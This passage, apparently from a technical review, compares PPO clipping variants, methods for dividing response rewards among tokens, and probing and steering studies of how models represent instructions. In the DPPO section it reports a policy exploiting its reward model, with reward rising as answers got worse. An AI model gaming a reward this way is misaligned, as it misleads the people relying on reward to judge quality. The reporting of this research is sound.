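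Measurements from a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also trained on mathematics, are more informative. Its clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 0.15 and often came at points where the policy was unsure what to write next. When the researchers removed both clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned noticeably faster. This worked better than removing either limit alone. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and removing only the lower one sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as the policy's choices became less varied.

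Their own method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), replaces the ratio test with a limit on the difference between the two probabilities, set at 0.15 to 0.2 in most experiments. A limit of 0.15 would stop further pushes on the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80, a difference of 0.19, but not on the one that rose from 0.90 to 0.99, a difference of 0.09. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores in five large RLVR experiments on mathematics.

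Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with a reward model, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to answer general prompts. After 150 steps, the average reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose from 59.4 for the starting model to 77.1 with GRPO and 80.9 with DPPO. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model and that higher reward no longer meant better answers.

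Another of their experiments shows that a limit can be essential even when it rarely applies. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. Without any limit, training collapsed despite a very low learning rate. To stabilize it, they only had to block further updates on tokens with negative advantages whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates. The evidence in *Back to Basics* that clipping was unnecessary therefore comes from the run without it, not from the 5% figure.

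Recomputing the stored probabilities can also destabilize training. Training stayed stable when DPPO limited change from the sampling software's own probabilities, but collapsed when it limited change from values that the training software had recomputed.

Clipping's uneven treatment of tokens may also help explain why training with random rewards sometimes improves a model's mathematics. Random increases and decreases in a token's probability should roughly cancel, but a token with probability 0.90 can never reach the upper limit and can reach the lower one. Clipping could therefore favor whatever the model already tends to write. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute over this explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. In their test, two checkpoints of the same model trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points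 on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the starting model matters as well as the training algorithm.

### One advantage, many ratios

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage but computes a separate ratio for each token. Before clipping, the gradient of each token's log-probability is weighted by its ratio times the advantage. Two tokens in the same response can therefore get different weights for reasons unrelated to how much each contributed to the reward.

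Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, argue that this weighting works reasonably well for bad responses but is backward for good ones. In a bad response, the tokens that have become more likely get the strongest push down. In a good response, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 has a ratio of 0.11, so it gets a weak push up, although its probability most needs to recover. A token that has already become more likely gets a stronger push. Over many updates, this favors tokens the policy is already confident about, and its answers become more repetitive.

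They tested this on mathematics with Qwen3-4B. Replacing the individual ratios in good responses with each response's average ratio improved accuracy and slowed the loss of variety. Their full method, asymmetric importance sampling policy optimization (ASPO), inverts the ratios in good responses, so the token with a ratio of 0.11 gets a weight of 9, subject to a cap. Tokens that have already risen past the usual limit still add nothing to the update.

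ASPO raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.6 with GRPO to 65.0 for Qwen3-4B, and from 63.3 to 65.7 for Qwen3-8B. On programming tasks, Qwen3-4B improved from 38.7 to 41.6. All these experiments used RLVR. An inverted ratio can't correct for old data as importance sampling is meant to, so the gains suggest that the ratio acts here mainly as a weight on each token's update.

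### Clipping whole responses

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the entire response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that the correction and the clipping should apply to the whole response because the reward does. They also object that each token's ratio is based on a single sample from many possible next tokens, so it adds noise instead of correcting for the difference between policies.

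The exact ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios, which varies widely with length. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 1.65. GSPO instead takes the geometric mean, which is 1.001 here:

response ratio = (probability of the response now / its probability when sampled)^(1 / number of tokens)

Suppose a four-token response has token ratios of 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, with a geometric mean of about 1.013. If the advantage is positive, GRPO drops only the first token from the update. GSPO would drop all four, because its upper limit in Zheng and colleagues' experiments was 1.0004.

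Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using RLVR on tasks such as mathematics and programming. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model improved more with the same amount of computation. Training was also more stable. After each update, roughly 10% of the experts that the model used for the same response changed, which made the ratios for individual tokens fluctuate. GSPO reduced the effect of these fluctuations by averaging over the response, while GRPO needed an extra procedure that reused the original choice of experts.

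The averaging has drawbacks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when GSPO clips a response, it discards the well-behaved tokens along with the rest, while an acceptable average can hide large changes at a few tokens. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO often needs tight limits to stay stable, which can slow learning. The objection about single samples also applies to GSPO's ratio, since it too comes from one sampled response. And because the ratio is a geometric mean and not the full product, it doesn't exactly correct for old data either.

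### Dropping the ratio but keeping the limit

GSPO's advantage seems to come from its clipping, not from weighting responses by their ratios. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with and without this weighting, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising, because the limits are so tight that most of the ratios left after clipping are very close to 1.

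The same appears to be true for token ratios, which can vary much more. Zhang and colleagues set GRPO's weights to 1 on Countdown but still used the ratios to decide which tokens to clip. Training remained stable and was only slightly slower. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, GRPO without the weights reached about the same final accuracy, and the policy's choices lost variety more slowly.

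If the ratio is needed only to decide when to stop changing a probability, a different test can replace it. LGPO's test uses only the current policy's probabilities, so the program doesn't have to recompute the old ones. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut training time by about 18%. They also report that LGPO's average mathematics score was 26.0 on one model and 34.0 on another, compared with 25.5 and 33.0 for GRPO.

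These tests of changing or dropping the ratio all used RLVR. For preference training, the closest evidence is still the *Back to Basics* run that removed both the ratio and clipping. Its responses were short and its policy changed slowly, so it doesn't show whether the same simplification would be safe for long responses or heavily reused data.

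## Dividing the response score among tokens

Standard PPO adds the score at the last token and relies on the critic to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to it, which critics did poorly in the mathematics experiments. Several groups have instead tried splitting the score first, so that every token has its own reward before the program computes advantages. Most have no labels for individual tokens, so they start from the same judgments of whole responses and calculate each token's share using a DPO model, the reward model or the policy's own probabilities.

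### The token rewards in a DPO model

A model trained with DPO implies a reward for each token:

token reward = β × log(DPO model's probability / reference model's probability)

Suppose β is 0.1. After "Apple, banana, cherry.", the reference model ends the response 60% of the time and begins a remark with "All" the other 40%. DPO training changes these figures to 95% and 5%. The end token then gets 0.1 × log(0.95 / 0.60) ≈ 0.046, and "All" gets 0.1 × log(0.05 / 0.40) ≈ −0.208. If no other probability has changed, every other token gets zero, so only the tokens where the two responses diverge contribute to the response scores.

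A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities. The token rewards therefore add up to β × log(DPO model's probability of the response / reference model's probability of it). This sum is DPO's implicit reward for the whole response, which replaces a reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. In this example, it is 0.046 for the bare list and −0.208 for the smoothie answer.

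DPO's loss depends only on these totals, so it doesn't directly check how the model spreads them over tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) and *DPO Meets PPO* explain why the individual terms could still be meaningful. If a policy is optimal for some set of token rewards under a KL penalty, then for each token:

β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) = r + V(after) − V(before)

Here r is the token's true reward and V is the value of the text. When the terms are added, the other values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for both responses in a pair.

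According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), *From r to Q* demonstrates that DPO can assign credit to tokens. But the derivation assumes an optimal policy, and a real DPO model has learned from a limited number of pairs. *From r to Q* also shows that any language model is optimal for some reward function, so the formula will always produce token rewards, whether or not they match what the annotators cared about.

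Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method in *DPO Meets PPO*, trains a DPO model and uses it to score the policy's rollouts. Each token gets its DPO reward minus the usual KL penalty. A small reward model adds a score at the last token, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. PPO then computes advantages from these rewards.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general preference data and varied when the reward arrived.

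| Method | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard (style-controlled) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO with a reward model | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO's rewards, all at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO's rewards, at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, with the total set to the reward model's score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO and PPO differ in several ways, including the size of the reward model, so the comparison between them is hard to interpret. The three rows that change only the timing of RTO's rewards are more informative, and in those rows earlier rewards did better. In the last row, the researchers subtracted the DPO total at the last token, so that each response received exactly the reward model's score. The results barely changed, which suggests the gain came mostly from where the reward was placed.

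The paper also proves that token rewards can make learning much faster. With ten possible tokens and responses of five tokens, a learner that sees only total scores may have to try all 100,000 responses to find the best one. A learner that sees the token rewards needs to try about 100, if the best response is likely enough. But the proof assumes the learner sees the true token rewards, while RTO has to infer them from preferences.

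### Changes in the reward model's score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, get the shares from an existing reward model. RED, short for reward redistribution, gives each token the change in the reward model's output:

token reward = output after the token − output before it

Suppose the reward model outputs 0.2 for the fruit prompt alone, 0.9 after "Apple, banana, cherry." and −0.5 after the remark about smoothies. Each part of the response gets the change in output, so the list gets 0.7 and the remark gets −1.4. The total is −0.7, which is the final score minus the output for the prompt, because the intermediate outputs cancel. PPO receives these token rewards minus the KL penalty. RED needs no further training and very little extra computation.

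RED's weakness is that the reward model never learned to score unfinished text. In Huang and colleagues' summarization example, RED would give the end token 0.41, which is the valid score of 0.65 at that token minus the meaningless output of 0.24 at the token before.

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from the Nectar dataset. RED raised the average reward from 1.46 with ordinary PPO to 3.48, and the share of answers GPT-4 preferred to the SFT model's from 33.5% to 59.5%. The benefit was much less clear with newer models. With Llama 3, wins rose from 38.0% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. With Qwen2.5, wins rose by 5 points and losses by 6.5. Both newer models earned a higher average reward, but their answers did not clearly improve in GPT-4's judgment.

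### Wrong shares with the right total

The tokens' shares can add up to the correct response score even when the individual shares are wrong. Suppose a prompt asks, "Is a tomato a fruit? Answer with one word and a full stop." A correct answer adds 1 to the score, and an exclamation mark subtracts 0.5. Each response has two tokens.

| Response | Score | Correct shares | Wrong shares |
|---|---|---|---|
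| Yes . | 1.0 | 1.0 and 0 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| Yes ! | 0.5 | 1.0 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 1.0 |
| No . | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |

The wrong shares penalize "Yes" and reward "No", but the shares in every row still add up to the right total. If a program uses each share directly as the token's advantage, it will teach the policy to answer "No". PPO with λ at 1 avoids this mistake because it also counts later rewards. "Yes" followed by a full stop has a return of 1.0, and "No" followed by a full stop has a return of 0. After "Yes", the return for the full stop is still 0.5 higher than for the exclamation mark.

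In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a certain way of changing rewards, called potential-based shaping, never changes which policy is best:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state (the text so far), as long as it is zero once the response ends. The wrong shares in the table come from putting the whole score on the last token and then applying a potential of −0.5 after "Yes" and 0.5 after "No". When γ is 1, the added terms cancel over the response, except for the potential of the prompt. The scores of all responses to a prompt therefore shift by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same, with or without a KL penalty.

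RED fits this form, with the reward model's output for the unfinished text as the potential. So does the version of RTO in the last row of its table. The theorem guarantees that neither method changes the goal of training, but the same would be true of arbitrary shares, so it doesn't show that the shares these methods assign are correct.

The theorem also limits how much correct shares can help. A critic trained on the new rewards learns values that are lower by exactly the potential. Once the critic is accurate, the potential cancels out and the advantages are the same as before. Shaping can therefore speed up learning only while the critic is inaccurate, much as a better starting guess for the critic would.

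Li and colleagues' experiments support the idea that inaccurate shares can still be useful. They added random noise to RED's token rewards, with the noise as large as the rewards' normal variation, and adjusted the last token's reward to correct the total. Training still produced higher rewards than ordinary PPO. But poor shares can do harm. Dividing the score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier token, gave an average reward of −0.43 on Nectar, compared with 1.46 for PPO.

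### Token rewards from contrasting prompts

The shaping theorem covers rewards that an algorithm sums over the response. Some methods instead adjust the loss or the advantages directly, so dividing the score wrongly among tokens can change what the policy learns.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, start with preference pairs. They show the model its own answer with two different instructions, one to rewrite it to be better and one to make it worse. The model doesn't write either version. The program only checks how probable each original token is under the two instructions:

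token reward = p(better) / (p(better) + p(worse)) − 0.5

A token with a probability of 0.02 under the "better" instruction and 0.18 under the "worse" one gets a reward of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. These rewards don't have to add up to a response score. They are used in an extra term in DPO's loss that makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. The term has more weight when the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

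With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, T-REG raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.0 to 50.8 and its Arena-Hard score from 35.9 to 40.3. The gains with Gemma-2-9B were smaller, at 1.4 and 1.6 points. When the extra term used token rewards from a DPO model instead of from contrasting prompts, Llama scored 49.8 and 36.9, so the prompts helped mainly on Arena-Hard.

Zhou and colleagues also tested RTO on these two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions. RTO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval with Llama (49.2 to 47.0) but lower with Gemma (67.6 to 68.9). RTO's large gains in the original experiments may therefore depend partly on the weaker starting model.

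### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing the score very finely can amplify noise, because annotators judge claims and sentences, not isolated tokens. Their method replaces each sentence with several alternatives and measures how the reward model's score changes. It estimates each sentence's influence from these changes, then divides the score among the sentences using a formula from bargaining theory, which prevents one sentence from receiving nearly all of it. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. These shares scale the advantages that PPO uses.

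All the shares are positive fractions of the total, so each sentence's credit has the same sign as the response's score. If the smoothie answer scores −0.5, the correct list gets part of the penalty along with the remark. The method can change how strongly training reinforces or penalizes each sentence, but it can't reinforce the good part of an answer with a negative score.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini rated responses from S2T-RLHF above those from ordinary PPO in 53% of comparisons and below them in 36.5%, with the rest tied. Dividing the score only among tokens made early training less stable at high learning rates, so it needs more careful settings. Under normal settings, however, it ended with a higher reward than dividing the score only among sentences.

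*SCAR* (2025) found that dividing the score among units larger than tokens can save computing time. It assigns credit with Shapley values, which average how much each part of a response adds to the score across different combinations of the other parts. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, dividing the score among short spans produced a similar reward curve to dividing it among tokens, but 1,000 training steps took 7 GPU hours instead of 48. The token-level version required too much compute to repeat, so the comparison uses only one run of each.

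### Using the reward model's activations

A reward model's activations contain more information than its score. In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) use these activations to correct noisy scores. Their method, GraphAE, samples eight responses to a prompt, compares the reward model's final activations for them, and moves the scores of similar responses closer together. For example, with a standard setting, scores of 1 and 0 become 0.67 and 0.33 if the two responses have a similarity of 1. If their similarity is close to zero, the scores hardly change. GRPO then computes advantages from the new scores, and all the tokens in a response still share one advantage.

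With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GraphAE raised GRPO's Arena-Hard score from 51.5 to 57.8 and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.3 to 42.9. The score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, barely changed. Moving all the scores toward the group average didn't produce these gains, and randomly reassigning the activations among the responses gave worse results than ordinary GRPO. The method therefore depended on matching each response with its own activations, which suggests that the activations contain useful information missing from the score. The method doesn't show which words in a response were good or bad.

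### Linking each constraint to the words that met or broke it

Methods that score each constraint separately start with more information. Their scores show that the smoothie answer failed because of its commentary, so they only have to find the commentary.

*Rubrics to Tokens* trains a second model to predict how relevant each token is to each constraint. For the training data, the researchers created responses that break a constraint, either by making a small change to a good response or by leaving the constraint out of the prompt, and a strong language model marked the relevant words. During reinforcement learning, a token's relevance counts as positive if the response met the constraint and negative if it didn't. The program standardizes these values within each response, averages them over the constraints, and adds half of the result to GRPO's usual advantage.

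Standardizing can give positive scores to tokens that had nothing to do with a response's failure. If a ten-token response breaks a constraint and only two tokens are relevant, those two get −2.0 and the other eight get +0.5. The researchers report that the full method beat their baselines on instruction-following benchmarks, including IFEval and AdvancedIF.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, don't need a separate model to find the relevant tokens. They first give each criterion its own part of the response's advantage:

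criterion's advantage = weight × (1 if met, 0 if not − share of the group that met it)

Suppose the fruit prompt has three equally weighted criteria: name three fruits, put them in the right order, and add no commentary. Every response in the group meets the first criterion, so it contributes zero, and half of the group meets each of the other two. A response that gets the order right but adds commentary receives +0.17 from the order criterion and −0.17 from the commentary criterion. The total is zero, so this response would give GRPO no training signal. CoCA can still reinforce the order and discourage the commentary.

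To divide each criterion's advantage among tokens, CoCA runs the policy over the response with and without the criterion in the prompt. It gives the largest weights to the tokens where adding the criterion changes the next-token probabilities most. The weights average 1, so they don't change the criterion's average advantage. The judge's verdict determines whether the credit is positive or negative.

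This separation matters because a detailed signal that does not depend on whether the response met each criterion can make the policy worse. When Zhu and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the predictions it made with the rubric in view, its average score on seven medical and scientific benchmarks fell from 55.3 before training to 50.4. Standard rubric training raised the score to 60.3, and CoCA improved on that by an average of 4.2%. The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and answer quality, not explicit constraints like those in the fruit prompt.

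*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses a similar comparison, but removes one reward's information at a time and keeps the rest. An example in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) shows why this can work better than removing everything at once. The prompt asked for three bullet points, a repeated word and a postscript. Removing only the postscript constraint produced the largest changes at the start of the postscript, while removing all the constraints produced the largest positive change at the token that ends the message. The two halves of "Postscript" had changes of −6.65 and +8.96, so the size of the change identified the relevant word, but the sign did not reliably indicate whether the word deserved credit.

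*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for a model that answers questions about images. The judge quotes the sentence that supports each verdict, and the criterion's advantage applies to every token up to the end of that sentence. Later tokens can't have caused the result, so they get none of that credit. In the smoothie answer, the penalty would still cover the correct list before the remark. The full method improved on GRPO with a reward only for the final answer, but the two differ in both their criteria and how they assign credit.

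### Testing whether the credit is correct

Benchmark gains don't show that a method gave credit to the right tokens. For example, training improved even when the researchers made RED's shares less accurate by adding noise to them.

Few studies directly test whether token rewards assign credit to the right tokens. Zhou and colleagues looked at three examples of token rewards after training with T-REG. In one, the prompt asked for only the first letter of "Test" to be a capital, but the response used capitals throughout. DPO gave the error a positive reward, while T-REG gave it a negative one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no quantitative results on credit assignment and knew of no benchmark for it.

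*Text2Grad* (2025) uses GPT-4o to quote the good and bad parts of a response, then converts the quotes into token rewards. In a check on two datasets, about 99% of the quotes matched the response exactly, so few were invented. The check didn't test whether GPT-4o chose the right parts. The labels in *Rubrics to Tokens* have the same limitation, because they also come from a language model.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used counterfactual edits as a more direct test. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a user profile, such as a preference for mornings, and compared its token probabilities with those under an empty profile. They then replaced a word that conflicted with the profile with one that agreed with it. The effect was concentrated on the relevant tokens. But they created the difference with prompts, not DPO training, so the result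 shows that token probabilities can be used to locate a preference, but doesn't show that DPO's token rewards can.

A similar test could check the methods in this section. For the smoothie answer, people would mark the words that broke the instruction, and researchers would measure how much of the penalty fell on those words. The researchers would also delete the remark and compare the change in the reward model's score with the credit its tokens had received. The two checks could give different results. If the reward model gives higher scores to friendly remarks, a method could divide the score accurately and still reward the words that people marked as wrong.

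## Whether models represent the instructions they follow

Preference training rewards responses that follow the instructions in the prompt, but it doesn't determine how the model follows them. The model might form an internal representation of the instruction and use it while writing, or it might have learned only many separate links between particular wordings and particular kinds of answer.

### Three claims and their tests

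When researchers say that a model represents an instruction, they may mean that its activations contain the instruction, that the activations can be used to predict whether the model will obey it, or that the model uses this information to write its answer. These claims need different evidence. For example, researchers could read clearly from a model's activations that the fruit prompt forbids commentary, yet the model might still add a smoothie recommendation to its answer.

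A probe can show that activations contain information about the instruction, but it can succeed on wording alone. If every prompt that forbids commentary includes the words "no commentary", the probe may detect only those words. A probe that detects the instruction itself should also work on rewordings such as "just the list, please".

To test whether activations predict obedience, researchers let the model answer, record whether each answer obeyed the instruction, and train a probe to predict this from activations before the answer began. If the model usually obeys requests to include a word and usually fails to avoid one, the probe can predict success just by detecting the type of request from its wording. To show that the activations carry information about success beyond the type of request, the probe has to beat a simple classifier given only the type, or work on types of instruction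 that were not in its training data.

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change its activations. They can do this by steering, which adds a direction to the activations, or by patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. If copying activations from a run with "no commentary" in the prompt into a run without it removes the smoothie remark, then those activations carried the instruction and the rest of the model used it. Steering is weaker evidence, because the added direction can change the output in ways that the model's own computation never would.

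### Predicting success before the answer begins

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's activations predict if it will follow an instruction (*Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*). They adapted five types of instruction from IFEval: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, include placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. They paired each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, and checked the models' answers with a program.

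They studied four models. Meta trained the two Llama 2 chat models with SFT and RLHF, including PPO. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini with SFT and DPO. Mistral has published little about how it trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

The main probe used activations from the last token of the prompt. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives scores on tasks and types of instruction that were not in the probe's training data.

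| Model | Probe, new tasks | Knowing only the instruction type | Probe, new instruction types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Heo and colleagues conclude that models may "know" before they start writing whether they will succeed. One reason to doubt this is that a predictor that ranked the five types of instruction by their success rates, and ignored everything else about the prompt, would have scored slightly higher than the probe on all four models. The middle column gives this predictor's scores, which Heo and colleagues did not report but which are calculated from their success rates for each type. Those rates varied widely. Phi-3-mini included the required keywords 94% of the time but ended with the required phrase only 14% of the time.

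The probe's success on new tasks is therefore weak evidence that the activations predict whether the model will obey, and not only the type of instruction. The probe may be detecting the type, which would also explain why it scores near chance on new types. Average scores were still between 0.44 and 0.57 when 23 types of instruction were used. Heo and colleagues take these results to mean that there may be no general direction for instruction-following. A fairer test would train and score a separate probe within each type.

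Their steering experiment provides some evidence of a causal effect. They added the probe's direction to the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt. Success rates rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, from 57% to 59% for the smaller Llama model and from 58% to 64% for Mistral, and the quality of the answers did not fall. Adding random directions instead lowered the success rate in all four models. The researchers fitted the probe's direction on the same prompts they used for the test, but they report similar, slightly worse results with separate prompts.

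They also asked what the direction represents. For 20 prompts that banned keywords, they changed the task to a more familiar one, made the instruction easier, or reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. In both Llama models, rewording moved the activations most closely along the probe's direction. They suggest this is why small changes to a prompt can determine whether a model obeys. However, the comparison covered only one type of instruction and did not test whether the models followed the reworded prompts more often.

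### Steering without a written instruction

A stronger test of whether activations can carry an instruction is to leave the instruction out of the prompt and add only its corresponding direction to the activations. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* with Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and two Gemma 2 models. Google trained the Gemma models with SFT and RLHF, while this version of Mistral had only been through SFT.

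To find the direction for the instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, they collected pairs of prompts that were identical except for that instruction. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, took the difference within each pair, and averaged the differences across pairs. Averaging over many different requests removes most of what is specific to any one of them.

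They then chose how much of the direction to add at each token:

amount added = average along the direction in prompts with the instruction − current value along the direction

If the average is 8 and the current value is 3, the program adds 5. This gives the model about as much of the signal as a written instruction normally would.

Without a written instruction, the models satisfied the format requirements about 10% of the time by accident. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering clearly helped two of the four models. The directions therefore carry usable information about the instruction, but they produce compliance much less reliably than the written instruction does.

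Some directions captured only the general idea of an instruction. When the researchers strengthened a direction for brevity, one model's film plot shrank from 324 words to 23. The direction also helped the model stay within limits of one to five sentences, though it didn't encode a particular number. Steering worked poorly for instructions to end with a specified sentence, because averaging over prompts that specify different sentences loses the particular sentence in each. *RealControlBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that also leaves the instruction out of the prompt, notes that exact strings and final sentences can be harder to steer than broad features such as capitalization.

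Instructions to avoid a word illustrate the difference between a model containing information and using it. Stolfo and colleagues computed a direction in a model's activations from prompts that banned a word. Adding this direction made the word more likely, because the activations had represented the word more strongly than the ban. To prevent the word, they had to compute the direction for including it and subtract that.

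Directions from the instruction-tuned Gemma models also worked in the base versions, which had only been pretrained, so the base models could already respond to them. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they worked better than directions computed from the base model itself.

### Splitting an instruction into features

A single direction can mix several concepts. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to separate them in two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained with SFT and DPO. The models were given instructions to translate a sentence, summarize it or include a keyword.

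Directions computed from a single wording of an instruction barely worked for other wordings with the same meaning. The researchers therefore wrote each instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese, and selected the features that most consistently became active when they added the instruction to a prompt.

One feature never made the model translate into French when added alone, even though it responded to text about translation and to names of languages, and so looked like a feature for the instruction to translate. Performance stayed near zero with fewer than five features and was best with 15, when the model complied fully about 25% of the time and at least partly about 70% of the time. Adding more than 15 made performance worse.

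The partial successes should be interpreted cautiously, since one example from He and colleagues is a garbled English sentence that contains the words "French translation". Their method also worked best in the last layer. In the smaller Gemma model, the rate of at least partial compliance fell from 64% there to 33% at layer 24, and steering failed at earlier layers. The last layer acts just before the model chooses its next token, and one of the selected features there directly promoted words such as "French" and "Paris". Steering this late may work by making certain words more likely, without reproducing how the model processes an instruction.

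### Tracking compliance during the answer

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) asked whether a model has a general signal that a response meets the instruction. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 2B IT and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on nine tasks, including writing a set number of words, producing JSON, avoiding a word, and writing in a given tone. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family with SFT, DPO and GRPO.

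They trained a specialist probe for each task to distinguish correct from incorrect responses, then trained a general probe on all nine tasks together. The general probe's average accuracy was 0.72 for Llama, 0.68 for Gemma and 0.63 for Qwen. The specialists averaged 0.76, 0.75 and 0.71. These averages cover every layer and position tested, including positions where all the probes failed, so they understate the probes' best performance.

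The difference of four to eight points is only modest evidence against a shared signal, and the general probe matched or beat the weakest specialists, such as the one for topic. Testing specialists on other tasks gave clearer evidence, because most transfer was weak. This fits Heo and colleagues' failure to find a direction that worked for new types of instruction. Some specialists did transfer well to certain tasks. For example, Llama's topic probe reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion.

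Rocchetti and Ferrara also removed the directions that one task's probe relied on and measured how much less accurate another task's probe became. They found only a few dependencies, which were often one-way. They call this causal evidence, but they measured the accuracy of probes, not what the models wrote. The experiment shows which information the probes shared but doesn't establish whether the models used it.

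Rocchetti and Ferrara's results at different points in generation appear to contradict those of Heo and colleagues. Their probes did no better than chance before the response began. During the response, the best linear probes reached 0.85 to 0.95, and accuracy peaked at the token that ends the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor their compliance while writing and do little planning in advance.

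The experiment's design makes the first part of this result inevitable. During the test, the models under study processed a fixed set of responses rather than writing new ones. The researchers had collected these responses from four language models and existing collections of text. For wrong answers, they used correct responses to other versions of the prompt. For instance, a 20-word sentence became a wrong answer to a request for five words.

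A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at the end of the prompt are the same whichever response comes next. Since half the supplied responses were right and half were wrong, no probe could have predicted from the prompt which kind would follow. The chance result is therefore no evidence for or against planning, and it conflicts little with the findings of Heo and colleagues, who tested models on their own answers.

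The results from probing during the response are more informative. A wrong answer to one prompt was a correct answer to another, so the label often couldn't be predicted from the response alone. The probe needed information about how well the response matched the prompt. This shows that the models' activations contain such information when they read a response, but not that the models use it to correct themselves while writing.

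A further test compared activations for responses to instructions with those for open-ended text that had no instruction. In Llama, the directions used by the probes were mostly inactive for open-ended text. In Qwen, they were often more active there than in responses to instructions, so its probes probably relied on general features of language. The open-ended text lacked the formatting of a chat prompt, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the instruction from that of the formatting.

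Activations can also contain an instruction that the model fails to report. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used further SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct five constraints on recipes. A probe could recover information about the constraints from the middle of the network, but the training made the model worse at describing them. The study didn't change the activations to test whether they affected what the model wrote. Part of the probe's success may have come from predicting which ingredients would never suit a dish.

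### What the end of an instruction carries

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) used patching to find where models store an instruction. They worked with the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has released checkpoints taken after pretraining, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. None of these checkpoints had been through reinforcement learning.

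The tasks included pairs with the same question but different instructions. For the adjective "cold", one instruction asks for the comparative, "colder", and the other for the antonym, "hot". The experiment had three steps:

1. Run the model on the instruction and the adjective, and save the activations at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop.
2. Run it on a filler token and the adjective, without the instruction.
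3. Repeat the second run, but replace the filler token's activations at one or more layers with the saved ones.

If the correct answer moves up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, the saved activations carry some of the instruction. The rise was largest at particular layers in each model. The activations were saved from before the adjective, so they cannot depend on which question the model would answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these activations instruction vectors.

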